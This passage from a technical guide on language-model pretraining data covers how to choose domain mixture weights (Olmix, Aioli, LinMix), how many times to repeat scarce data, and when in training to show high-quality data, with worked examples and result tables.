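subject to pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R for every domain j

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the mixture has moved from the natural shares q, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the solver finds a mixture with a lower predicted loss, but the real models trained on that mixture did worse. A solver that searches for the lowest prediction tends to pick mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates, and the penalty keeps it closer to mixtures that the proxies have covered. Of the values of λ that Chen and colleagues tried, 0.05 worked best.

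The last line caps each domain's repetition count at k, where Nⱼ is the number of tokens in domain j. The team has to add this limit separately because a proxy trains on so few tokens that it hardly repeats any, so its score doesn't reflect the effect of heavy repetition on a long run. With k set to 4, applying the cap only at this final stage gave a lower loss (0.765) than also restricting the proxies' mixtures (0.786), because the restricted proxies covered too narrow a range for a good fit.

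### A worked example

The invented corpus shows how these parts fit together. Let c be the share of code, so that web text has 1 − c, and suppose that the proxies have produced two formulas:

loss on text tasks = 0.7 + exp(−1.5(1 − c))

loss on code tasks = 0.4 + exp(−2c)

| Share of code | Loss on text | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (natural) | 0.94 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
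| 0.51 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 1.02 |

At the natural share, moving one percentage point from text to code lowers the code loss by 0.018 and raises the text loss by only 0.004. Each further move lowers the code loss by less and raises the text loss by more. At c = 0.51 both changes are 0.007, and the average loss reaches its minimum. By then the model is a good deal worse at text tasks than it was at the start. Because the average can improve while half of the tasks get worse, a team that cares more about text than code should give text more weight in the objective instead of relying on the average.

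Code makes up 5 percent of a corpus as large as the run, so a cap of k = 4 limits its share to 0.20. The average at that share is 1.04, and the team gets a little over half of the possible improvement. The KL penalty alone would have allowed a share of about 0.41, for an average of 0.98, so the cap takes effect first. If the team found more code, the chosen share would change even though both formulas stayed the same. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their web topics. As they loosened the cap, the share of software development rose steadily and that of literature fell, apparently because literature had been making up for a shortage of more useful text.

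UniMax also gives 0.20 here, without using any proxies. This is partly because there are only two domains, so once the cap fixes the share of code, the other domain gets the remainder. With 24 or 64 domains, the cap leaves many ways to divide up the rest.

### Changing the domains without starting again

Teams add, remove and split datasets during development, and each change makes the old mixture out of date. Suppose the team has settled on one part code to four parts web text, and then adds scientific papers to the invented corpus. It could train new proxies over all three domains. With mixture reuse, it instead keeps the one-to-four ratio, treats code and web text as a single domain, and searches only for the share of papers. If that share is 10 percent, the new mixture is 18 percent code, 72 percent web text and 10 percent papers.

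Mixture reuse saves few proxies with three domains and many more with dozens. If a team has 24 web topics and adds code in 15 programming languages, starting again involves 39 domains and, at 3(m + 1), 120 proxies. Reuse leaves 16 domains and needs 51 proxies. Chen and colleagues tested reuse on a sequence of five changes that ended with 64 domains. Full recalculation took 832 proxies and lowered the average loss by 12.2 percent compared with natural shares. Reuse took 216 proxies, 74 percent fewer, and lowered the loss by 11.6 percent. With about as many proxies as reuse, full recalculation lowered the loss by only 10.8 percent.

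By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training 832 proxies takes about three quarters as much compute as training one of the billion-parameter models in these tests, and training 216 takes about a fifth. Either search would be a small part of the compute needed for the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters. Reuse matters most to small teams and to anyone who changes the data often.

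The old ratios may no longer be right. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the exponential formula holds, the loss from reuse is at most a constant times the product of two things: how far the ideal ratios among the old domains have shifted, and how much the old and new domains affect the same tasks. Web pages about software development and a new collection of source code both affect programming tasks, so adding the code may make the web pages less necessary. Recalculating the share of the software development pages along with those of the new domains addresses this problem. This partial reuse took 272 proxies and gave a 12.0 percent improvement.

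The model trained on the best mixture from partial reuse took about 20,000 training steps to match the final loss that the natural-shares model reached after 61,000, making it 3.05 times as data-efficient. This large gain comes from the best of three repetitions and depends on how poor the natural shares were to begin with.

### The case for equal shares

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that none of five mixing methods consistently beat giving every source an equal share. (Mayee Chen is the first author of both *Aioli* and *Olmix*.) They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of two to seven sources and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token in natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 26 corresponds to an even guess among 26 tokens. With equal shares, perplexity ranged from about 17 to 47.

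| Method | Extra training runs | Wins over equal shares, out of 6 | Change in perplexity, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try ten mixtures, keep the best | 10 | 4 | −0.65 to +0.49 |
| Data mixing laws | 10 | 4 | −0.64 to +1.64 |
| Skill-It | 2 to 7 | 5 | −0.73 to +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 | −0.39 to +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 | −0.68 to +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 | −0.44 to −0.20 |

The five older methods won 17 of 30 comparisons, but they often lost by much larger margins than they won by. Aioli, the paper's new method, won all six of its comparisons, but by a modest 0.27 on average.

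There are two good reasons not to apply this result directly to a large run. First, the mixing laws were fitted to ten proxies for up to seven domains, while the rule from *Olmix* gives 24 for seven domains. The mixing laws did better in every comparison with two domains, for which the rule gives nine, and worse with seven, which suggests that they mostly needed more proxies. Second, the models were far from fully trained, as the longest runs used about 655 million tokens, or four per parameter, and 20 is a common minimum.

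Another reason is that Chen and colleagues scored each model in the *Aioli* tests on its average loss over the domains it had trained on, with every domain counting equally. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, show why this favours equal shares. In their theory, a model has room for a limited number of skills. Some of that room goes to basic skills that all domains share, and the rest is divided among the specialised skills of each domain. If the training shares are hᵢ, training fills the room in whatever way makes Σᵢ hᵢLᵢ as small as possible. The final test measures Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ, where wᵢ is the importance of domain i. Setting h equal to w makes the two sums the same, so no other shares can do better, and if the test counts every domain equally, the best shares are equal too.

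That argument leaves out the number of examples. A model that has seen little of a domain learns its skills imprecisely, and Dai and Zheng add a second term for this:

Lᵢ ≈ cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(Dhᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

The first term is the loss from skills that did not fit in the model, where xᵢ is the capacity that goes to domain i. The second term shrinks as Dhᵢ, the number of training tokens from the domain, grows. Eᵢ is a floor on the loss. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to small runs. Because some domains are slower to learn, the best shares shift from w towards those domains.

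The theory uses a simplified, linear model of learning and assumes that the specialised skills of different domains do not overlap. Its formula still predicted the losses of 64 models, each with a billion parameters, with an average error of 1.5 percent. The best earlier law had an average error of 2.2 percent and has seven times as many constants to fit. Dai and Zheng also compared their calculated mixtures with equal shares in three experiments on models of 122 to 310 million parameters. The calculated mixture had the lowest perplexity each time, even though the test favoured equal shares by counting all domains equally. The theory also predicts that the best mixture changes with the size of the model and of the training run. Using only small runs, the researchers calculated a mixture for a billion-parameter model that matched one derived from a wide range of runs, including some at the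 larger size.

*Olmix* answers the objection less directly, because its main comparison is with natural shares. Those can be very lopsided in large web corpora, so beating them by 12 percent doesn't prove that equal shares would have done worse. But equal shares have their own problem, because they depend on how someone has divided the data into domains. The final set of 64 domains in the *Olmix* tests includes 15 for code, one for each programming language. Equal shares would give code 15/64 of the mixture, or 23 percent. If the team had left all the code in one domain, the same files would have received 1/50, or 2 percent.

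Equal shares seem hard to beat when a team has a few sensible domains, cares about them equally and has plenty of text in each. They are a much less obvious choice when the domains are dozens of web topics of very different sizes and the tasks match none of them. A team in doubt can test equal shares with little compute by including them, limited by its repetition cap, among the mixtures it tries on proxy models.

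### Adjusting the shares during the run

The Aioli method needs no proxies because it adjusts the shares while the main model trains. It uses part of each round for short spells of training that each concentrate on one domain, and after each spell it records how much the loss fell on every domain. These measurements give a table in which Aᵢⱼ is how much training on domain j reduces the loss on domain i. Aioli then multiplies the share of domain j by exp(η Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ) and rescales the shares to add up to one, so the domains that reduced the loss most overall get larger shares.

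The table captures how training on one domain can help with another, which DoReMi does not account for. Skill-It, an earlier online method, also uses such a table, but builds it from separate runs that each train on a single domain, and its entries become outdated as the model improves. Chen and colleagues compared the tables behind several methods with effects they measured directly, and found that methods with more accurate tables tended to do better.

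Online adjustment is most useful for correcting a mixture chosen from tests that were too short. When the researchers limited the search to half the steps of one full run, the mixing-law method chose shares for the seven sources that gave a perplexity of 37.7, far worse than the 26.4 from equal shares. Using Aioli to adjust the shares during the full run lowered perplexity to 25.7. Aioli improved 28 of 30 such combinations. Online adjustment requires repeatedly measuring the loss on every domain, and it makes a training run harder to plan because nobody knows in advance how much of each source the run will use.

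Merging models can also reduce the number of training runs. Chen and colleagues report in *Aioli* that earlier researchers trained separate models on different parts of a corpus and averaged their parameters to imitate a model trained on a mixture of those parts. This let them test each new combination by averaging parameters again instead of training another model.

### LinMix and hundreds of domains

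Finer domains should allow better mixtures, but they make it harder to work out what each domain contributes. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) traces the difficulty to the way researchers draw their random mixtures. It divides a web corpus into 288 domains by topic and format, such as news about politics, and caps each at about 5.6 times its natural share so that the full training run would not repeat any text. Almost every widely varied random mixture broke at least one cap. The remaining mixtures stayed close to the natural shares, so proxy models trained on them get nearly the same scores.

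LinMix makes the mixtures as different as the caps allow. It puts the domains in random order and fills each to its cap until the shares add up to one, so that nearly every domain is either at its maximum or absent. The next proxy uses the reverse order, which includes most of what the previous one left out. With such strong contrasts, a plain linear formula is enough:

f(p) = β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + βₘpₘ

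Each β measures how valuable a domain is compared with the average. The team chooses the final mixture by raising the most valuable domain's share to its cap, then the next most valuable domain's, and so on until the shares add up to one.

With 288 domains, the old sampling gave poor predictions whatever formula the researchers fitted. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was at most 0.39, even with 1,024 proxies, more than the 867 that 3(m + 1) would give. Many proxies are therefore not enough if their mixtures are too similar. LinMix's linear formula, fitted to proxies with 30 million parameters, ranked the mixtures for models with 60 and 100 million parameters with a correlation of at least 0.95.

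Baniecki and colleagues then trained billion-parameter models and tested them on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. With 24 domains, the Olmix procedure raised accuracy on ARC from 43.7 to 48.6 percent, and LinMix raised it to 51.0. With 288 domains, Olmix scored 43.5, the same as with natural shares, while LinMix scored 51.1. The finer division therefore barely changed LinMix's accuracy on ARC, but it raised its accuracy on HellaSwag from 56.8 to 61.5 percent.

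The linear formula gives the hundredth page on a topic the same value as the first, which is a weakness at 24 domains. When used to optimize for HellaSwag, it put the whole budget into four topics, and the resulting model scored 54.3 percent, no better than with natural shares. The 56.8 percent score came from a version with diminishing returns, and a team has to decide for itself when to use it. Baniecki and colleagues also trained only one model for each mixture, so small differences between methods mean little.

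### The tasks decide the mixture

In a larger experiment, Baniecki and colleagues divided web text, mathematics and code into 40 domains and trained four-billion-parameter models on mixtures aimed at different tests. The LinMix mixture for HellaSwag used less mathematics and code. The one for MBPP, a set of small programming problems, used more programming languages and web pages about software, and the one for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, used more mathematics and science. These mixtures raised the share of MBPP problems solved from 30.4 percent with natural shares to 44.4 percent, and the GSM8K score from 21.4 to 33.7 percent. Each score comes from a separate model aimed at that test, and a single mixture for all three tests would presumably gain less on each.

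Setting the weights by formula does not guarantee an improvement. The RegMix mixture for GSM8K scored 13.5 percent, well below the score from sampling sources at their natural shares, even though the researchers had asked for mathematics.

A narrow target can lead to mixtures that few developers would choose by hand. In the 24-topic experiment, the four topics that LinMix raised to their caps for HellaSwag were health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Each cap was about six times the topic's natural share. The first three topics make sense for a test about everyday scenes, and the fourth may too, but a company building an assistant would probably not want that much adult content.

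Averaging over many tasks involves the same kind of choice, though it is less obvious. In the invented example, the best share of code was 0.51 when text and code tasks counted equally. The same two formulas give 0.20 with three text tasks for every code task, and 0.82 with three code tasks for every text task. Chen and colleagues count each subject group of the MMLU exam and each programming language in their code tests as a separate task. Someone who adds five more programming languages to the tests therefore shifts the training data towards code, possibly without realising it.

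A domain that helps with none of the tests gets a small share of the mixture or none, however much users might value it. LinMix gives nothing to a domain with a below-average effect as long as better ones can fill the mixture. The KL penalty in Olmix keeps every share above zero but can leave it tiny. If all the tests are in English, both methods measure the benefit of Arabic text only by its effect on English scores. A team that needs Arabic can add Arabic tests to the average or set a minimum share, and the minimum is safer when the available tests are poor.

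## Choosing how many times to repeat scarce data

For a domain of n tokens with weight h, in a run of T tokens, the repetition count introduced earlier is

r = T·h / n

WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia's best articles, contains about 117 million tokens. At a weight of 5 percent in a 10-billion-token run, the model trains on 500 million tokens of WikiText, or about 4.3 passes. In a trial run one sixteenth as long, with the same weight, it trains on 31 million tokens, or about 0.27 of a pass. Only the long run repeats WikiText, so the trial can't show whether the repetition does harm.

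### The four-pass rule

For several years, teams relied on a rule of thumb from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. According to Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, that study found that training for about four passes over a dataset worked almost as well as training on the same amount of fresh text. More passes brought worthwhile gains until about 16, and the gains ended at about 40.

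The 2023 study converted repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. If a dataset has U distinct tokens and the model makes R further passes after the first,

effective tokens = U · (1 + c·(1 − e^(−R/c)))

where the constant c sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, refitted this formula to the 2023 runs and obtained c = 23.8. With that value, four passes are worth 3.8 passes of fresh text, sixteen are worth 12.1, and no number of passes is worth more than 24.8.

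Too much repetition makes real models overfit. They learn the exact wording of documents they have seen many times and get worse at predicting other text of the same kind. The formula leaves out this harm. Its curve flattens but never turns down, which implies that too much repetition only wastes computation.

### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, with up to 16 passes. They fitted an ordinary scaling law to the single-pass runs and used it to predict the others as if every repeat were fresh. The actual losses were higher, by an amount that grew with each pass, so they added a term for it:

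loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The next two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters (N) and too little training text, where repeated text counts as much as new text. The last term is the overfitting penalty. Its exponent δ came out at 1.68, so doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty. The penalty also grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows.

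The fitted constants give the following values for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million distinct tokens. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| Passes | Loss from too little text | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The best number of passes is about eight. For a model four times as large, the same calculation gives a number between three and four. Four passes bring most of the available gain in both cases, which may be why the old rule worked well.

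The researchers also tested the law by training the models it predicted would be best. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a law that ignores repetition predicts that 700 million parameters and 10 passes are best, and a model trained that way had a perplexity of 20.4. The 2023 law predicts 950 million parameters and 7 passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. The new law predicts 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which gave 17.7. This last model was about twice the size of any used to fit the new law, so the law held up in at least one modest extrapolation.

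### Scarce text in a mixture

These experiments repeated the whole training set, but pretraining teams more often repeat one small domain and keep the rest of the mixture fresh, which changes the result considerably. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, for example 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English. The number of repetitions that gave the lowest loss on German rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. A given model began to overfit at about the same number of repetitions whether they resulted from a high mixture weight or a small dataset.

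Their law counts the two kinds of text separately:

D = (1 − h)T + τ·n·(1 + c(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c)))

loss = E + A/D^α + γh

The first part of D is the fresh text, which keeps growing with the run. The second is the scarce text, whose value levels off as in the 2023 formula. The parameter τ sets how much a scarce token is worth relative to a fresh one, and the term γh penalizes giving the scarce domain more weight. To choose a mixture, the team calculates the loss for every h and picks the h with the lowest loss.

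The law is useful but imprecise. In the median case, the best mixture reached the same loss as the mixture the law selected with 26 percent fewer tokens. For a law that ignores repetition, the figure was 88 percent. The number of repetitions does not have to be exact, however. In tests with two scarce domains, a broad range of counts did at least as well as the best count did with 10 percent less computation.

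A team can sometimes avoid the problem by loosening a filter. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of a web corpus by quality score (26 million tokens) with larger, slightly worse selections. The top 5 percent worked best early in training, but the top 10 percent overtook it after about 5 billion tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 percent and 2.80 with the top 1 percent. This supports the earlier argument that the right strictness depends on the length of the run. However, the test text was the data used to train the quality classifier, so the loss reflects closeness to that style more than general quality.

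A corpus sorted into quality bands has a repetition count for every band. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, give each band d an information density f_d and add up what the model gains from all of them:

information = Σ f_d·M_d·log K·(1 − e^(−λ·r_d / log K))

M_d is the number of distinct tokens used from the band, r_d is its repetition count, K is the length of the run, and λ depends on model size. Loss then falls as a power of the total. The researchers fitted the law to 27 runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted losses for new mixtures and for models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15 percent.

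For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, a search using this law gave half the mixture to the best 5 percent of the corpus and nearly all the rest to the next 15 percent. Because the training run was as long as the corpus, the model made about 10 passes through the top band and 3.3 through the next. It beat four others trained on different mixtures. Liu and colleagues had also compared two 850-million-parameter models, one with about 16 passes through the top band and one with about 10. They did equally well early in training, but the model with 16 passes improved more slowly later and finished worse.

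### Repetition mismatch

Small trial runs can mislead a team about scarce data even if they are otherwise sound. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error in *Repetition Mismatch*. They mixed FineWeb, a large web corpus, with either WikiText or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed, and trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. The full runs covered about 3.74 billion tokens with WikiText and 3.84 billion with PubMed. For each run length, they varied the mixture in steps of five percentage points to find the one with the lowest loss on unseen WikiText or PubMed text.

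For the largest model, the best mixture in a short run of 234 million tokens was pure WikiText. That is reasonable, since it means only two passes over WikiText. In the full run, pure WikiText would mean 32 passes, and the best mixture was 85 percent FineWeb and 15 percent WikiText, or 4.8 passes over WikiText. Choosing the mixture from the short run would therefore overstate the best share of WikiText by 85 percentage points.

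The remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the run. If a trial is one sixteenth as long and uses only one sixteenth of the WikiText articles, then

r = (T/16)·h / (n/16) = T·h / n

and each weight produces the same number of passes as in the full run. With this change, the short run's best mixture was 95 percent FineWeb and 5 percent WikiText, an error of 0.10. The table gives the errors for every model when the researchers used only the shortest run.

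| Parameters | WikiText, whole set | WikiText, one sixteenth | PubMed, whole set | PubMed, one sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Subsampling made the prediction worse for the smallest model. In the full run, this model did best with 75 percent WikiText, or 24 passes over it. One sixteenth of WikiText is 7.3 million tokens, which the researchers suggest is too little distinct text for a small model to learn from.

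The advantage also disappears when a team can run longer trials. Zhou and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best repetition counts from several ordinary runs of increasing length and extended it to the full run. With two lengths, the error for the 1.17-billion-parameter model was 0.09 on WikiText and 0.13 on PubMed, about the same as from one subsampled run. With three and four lengths on WikiText, it was 0.05 and 0.01, while the subsampled runs gave 0.22 and 0.11. The subsampled run is therefore no more accurate than a good extrapolation, but it uses fewer tokens. For each mixture tried, it uses 6 percent as many tokens as the full run, compared with 19 percent for two ordinary lengths and 94 percent for four. A sweep of ten mixtures at 6 percent each still uses more than half as many tokens as a full run.

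When the data included both WikiText and PubMed, one subsampled length was not enough to predict the best mixture. For the 757-million-parameter model, using one length gave a prediction of 85 percent FineWeb, but 65 percent was best. Adding a second length corrected this. For the 124-million-parameter model, it took four lengths to get very close to the best loss.

Zhou and colleagues trained most configurations only once, but they repeated ten, and the variation between repeats was far smaller than the main differences in their results. These results are relevant to any method that chooses weights from short trials, including Olmix, whose cap limits repetition but does not measure its effect.

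### Larger models and the best count

Several of these studies found that larger models tolerate fewer passes. Wang and Kanamori (2026) show this most clearly in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. They kept a pool of 100 million scarce tokens at 80 percent of the mixture, so each extra pass also lengthened the run. On Wikipedia text, the best count they tried was 48 for a model with 35 million parameters, 32 for one with 50 million and 24 for one with 80 million. On a set of formal mathematics and code, a model with 520 million parameters had a loss about 0.5 nats lower after 8 passes than after 16, even though it trained on half as many tokens. The loss was lower after 8 passes in all twelve pairs of runs.

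Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of repetitions rose slightly as models grew when the training run lengthened in proportion to model size. They used the same ratio of tokens to parameters at every size, always above 100, and increased the amount of distinct scarce text in step. When they kept the amount of training data the same for every model, the best number fell as models grew, as in the other studies.

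The two results are compatible because the larger models in the first kind of experiment have much less text to learn from. Wang and Kanamori's best 520-million-parameter run on mathematics and code had only about two tokens per parameter. Sedova and colleagues' German experiments fall in between, with about 100 tokens per parameter but a fixed pool of scarce text. For 50 million German tokens, the best weight was 9.5 percent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million. At about 100 tokens per parameter, both weights amount to about 20 passes over the German text.

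There is still some tension with the penalty law, because the constants from Lovelace and colleagues imply that if distinct text grows in proportion to the model, the best number of repetitions falls as both grow. They fitted that law to single datasets, mostly in shorter runs, so it may not apply to long runs on a mixture.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best number of passes over the data depended more on the kind of text than on the size of the model. It was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for both Wikipedia and medical text. Domains with a lower final loss tolerated more passes. The correlation was −0.94, but with only four domains this is weaker evidence than it looks. Their explanation is that each pass teaches the model more of the real pattern and also more of the noise, so repetition starts to hurt later when the text has less noise. Varying the amount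 of distinct text from 2.5 to 10 percent of the run barely changed the best number of passes.

Li and colleagues also tested the four-pass rule directly by comparing repeated text with the same number of fresh tokens. Four passes through a quarter as much mathematics text worked almost as well as one pass through the full amount. Wikipedia text became much less useful after two passes. One possible explanation is that mathematics text repeats a limited number of methods while each encyclopedia article has its own facts, but the experiment did not test this.

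### Training settings that allow more passes

The best number of passes also depends on training settings such as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and makes it harder for a model to memorise. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient of their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the best configuration went from two passes to six, and its perplexity fell from 23.1 to 20.3. In single-pass runs the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every budget, so it helps only when a team has to repeat its data.

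The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, also affects how many times data can be repeated. Teams usually lower it towards the end of a run. Li and colleagues found that the earlier this decline began, the fewer passes a model could take before its loss rose. They used a constant rate by default, which allowed the most repetition, so the numbers of passes they report may be too high for a run with a long decline.

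Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, combined several methods designed for many passes over the same data. They divided a run into 64 cycles, saved the model at the end of each, and averaged the saved models' predictions. They also passed the text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could be used to memorise it. On descriptions of molecules, the individual saved models levelled off at a loss of about 0.600 nats, while their averaged predictions reached 0.5935. Ordinary repetition with tuned settings gave 0.6095.

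An ordinary model would have needed up to 56 times as much distinct data to match the full method on molecules, and up to 24 times as much on DNA and crystal structures. Some of the methods came from earlier work on text, but these multiples are not for text. Averaging 64 models also means running all of them for each prediction, which would be expensive in a widely used assistant.

### Repetition in fine-tuning

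In supervised fine-tuning, far more repetition can be useful. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on long reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. Each run had at most 51,200 updates with one example per update, so it could use 51,200 different examples once or 400 examples 128 times each. The scores below are average accuracies, in percent, on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

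| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 12.4 |

The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for the single-pass run, so the comparison did not favour repetition. Olmo3-7B also lost less general knowledge, measured by the MMLU exam, when it repeated 200 examples than when it trained on new ones for the same number of updates. But too much repetition hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B, which did best at eight passes and had lost more than half of its accuracy by 128.

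One reason for the difference from pretraining is that a pretraining document may contain facts that appear nowhere else, so replacing it with a repeat loses information. The reasoning traces mostly show the model how to do something it can already partly do before fine-tuning, which is to reason at length, then stop and give an answer. Olmo3-7B finished 24 percent of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, and about 89 percent after 32 passes. Traces that ended in wrong answers also worked about as well as correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning the form of the solutions more than their content.

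The other reason is that pretraining studies usually judge a model by its loss on unseen text, while benchmark scores depend only on its answers. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw loss rise with more passes, because the model became more confident in wording that differed from the unseen traces, but its answers still improved. They regard the underlying mechanism as an open problem.

More distinct examples can still help. With traces from a good teacher model, raising the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates increased the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0 to 66.6 percent. The result may also not hold for fine-tuning runs as large as the K2 Team's.

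### Choosing a count

Before pretraining, a team should remove near-duplicates from the scarce domain, since they add uncounted repeats, and count the tokens that remain. It can then calculate r for each weight it is considering. For WikiText in the 10-billion-token run, weights of 2.3, 4.7 and 9.4 percent give two, four and eight passes. Those are sensible counts to try first in a mixture with plenty of fresh text, though a small model may need more passes.

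The next step is a trial that shrinks the model, the run and the scarce dataset by the same factor. With a factor of four, the trial would cover 2.5 billion tokens and use 29 million tokens of WikiText. This keeps the repetition count and the ratio of tokens to parameters the same, and each trial takes about one sixteenth of the full run's compute. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a count that is safe for the small model will then be safe for the large one. The trial should also use the full run's weight decay and pattern of learning rates. The failure of the 30-million-parameter model suggests that everything should not be shrunk too far.

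If the full model will have fewer tokens per parameter than the trials, its best repetition count is probably lower. Wang and Kanamori's method suits this case. They trained models of three small sizes with seven different counts and, for each count, fitted a straight line to the excess loss against the logarithm of model size. They then extended the lines to the full size to get a shortlist of three counts. On biomedical and legal text, the shortlist included the best of the seven counts for models with 200 and 520 million parameters. Testing only those three at 520 million would have taken about a third as much compute as testing all seven, even including the small runs.

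When two repeat counts give nearly the same loss, the lower one is usually better because it leaves more of the mixture for other text. If even the best count leaves the domain with too little weight, the team needs more distinct text, from a looser filter or a new source.

The clearest sign of too many passes is that loss on unseen text from the domain rises while loss on the repeated documents keeps falling. Near-copies of training documents in the unseen text can hide this overfitting. Wang and Kanamori found that the loss on such copies was 0.13 nats below that of clean text after one pass and 0.55 nats below after 48. General web text is a poor substitute for unseen text from the domain, since Li and colleagues saw almost no change in loss on news and scientific papers when they replaced fresh mathematics with repeats. A good result early in the run can also mislead, as Liu and colleagues'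 comparison of 16 and 10 passes showed.

When fine-tuning on reasoning traces, a team should track how often the model's top prediction matches the next token in the training examples. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, benchmark accuracy stopped improving at about the point where this figure approached 100 percent. If benchmark accuracy then falls, the team should go back to a lower number of repetitions. A rise in loss on unseen traces is not enough reason to stop.

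## Choosing the order in which data is shown

A team can choose when a model sees a document as well as how often. If mathematics makes up 5 percent of a run, the team can spread it throughout by shuffling or save it all for the last 5 percent. In a single-pass run, each document contributes to only one update, so its effect on the finished model depends on the size of that update and how much of it later updates undo.

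### How position changes a document's influence

A model with a single parameter w shows both effects. Suppose that each document's loss is ½(w − a)², which is lowest at a value a that differs from document to document. A gradient step with learning rate η moves w to (1 − η)w + ηa. After T steps, w is a weighted average of its starting value and all the values of a, and the document at step t has the weight

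ηₜ · (1 − ηₜ₊₁) · (1 − ηₜ₊₂) · … · (1 − η_T)

The first factor is the learning rate when the document appears. The other factors multiply to the fraction of its effect that survives later updates. With a constant rate, the last document counts most. But teams usually lower the rate towards the end, because large steps keep pushing the parameters about at random, and a low rate also shrinks the effect of the last documents. For a run of 10,000 steps with a peak rate of 0.01, the formula gives these results:

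| Learning rate | Share of the final value due to the last 1,000 steps | Most influential document |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | over 99.9 percent | the last |
| Constant, then falling to zero over the last 1,000 steps | 99 percent | about 320 steps before the end |
| Falling steadily to zero over the whole run | 39 percent | about 1,000 steps before the end |

A real model forgets far less than this, because it has billions of parameters and documents on different subjects partly affect different ones. The best position for high-quality data can still come before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) looks for that position by measuring the finished model's loss on its training text, in the order the model saw it. When the learning rate falls in steps, the loss can be lowest on text seen well before the end of the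 run. The researchers also trained several models, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run, and the best position was where this loss was lowest. They can predict the loss curve from the training settings, so a team can choose the position without finishing a run first.

### Saving the best data for the decay phase

Many teams now use a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls sharply. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over almost the whole run. Under WSD, loss drops quickly in the decay phase as the random movement of the model's weights dies down. Teams put their best data in this phase because the rate is still high when it begins and little text comes afterwards to overwrite what the model has learned.

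*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares cosine and WSD learning-rate schedules on a small model, with and without a larger share of curated data in the last 10 percent of training. WSD with the extra curated data scored best. Without that data, the two schedules scored about the same. Adding it to the cosine run slightly lowered the score, and the developers suspect that by then the learning rate was too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

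The learning rate schedule matters much more when the valuable data is scarce. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million distinct tokens from a target domain. When the mathematics text came at the end of the run, lowering the learning rate over only the last 10 percent of training worked as well as lowering it throughout with 28 times more mathematics text.

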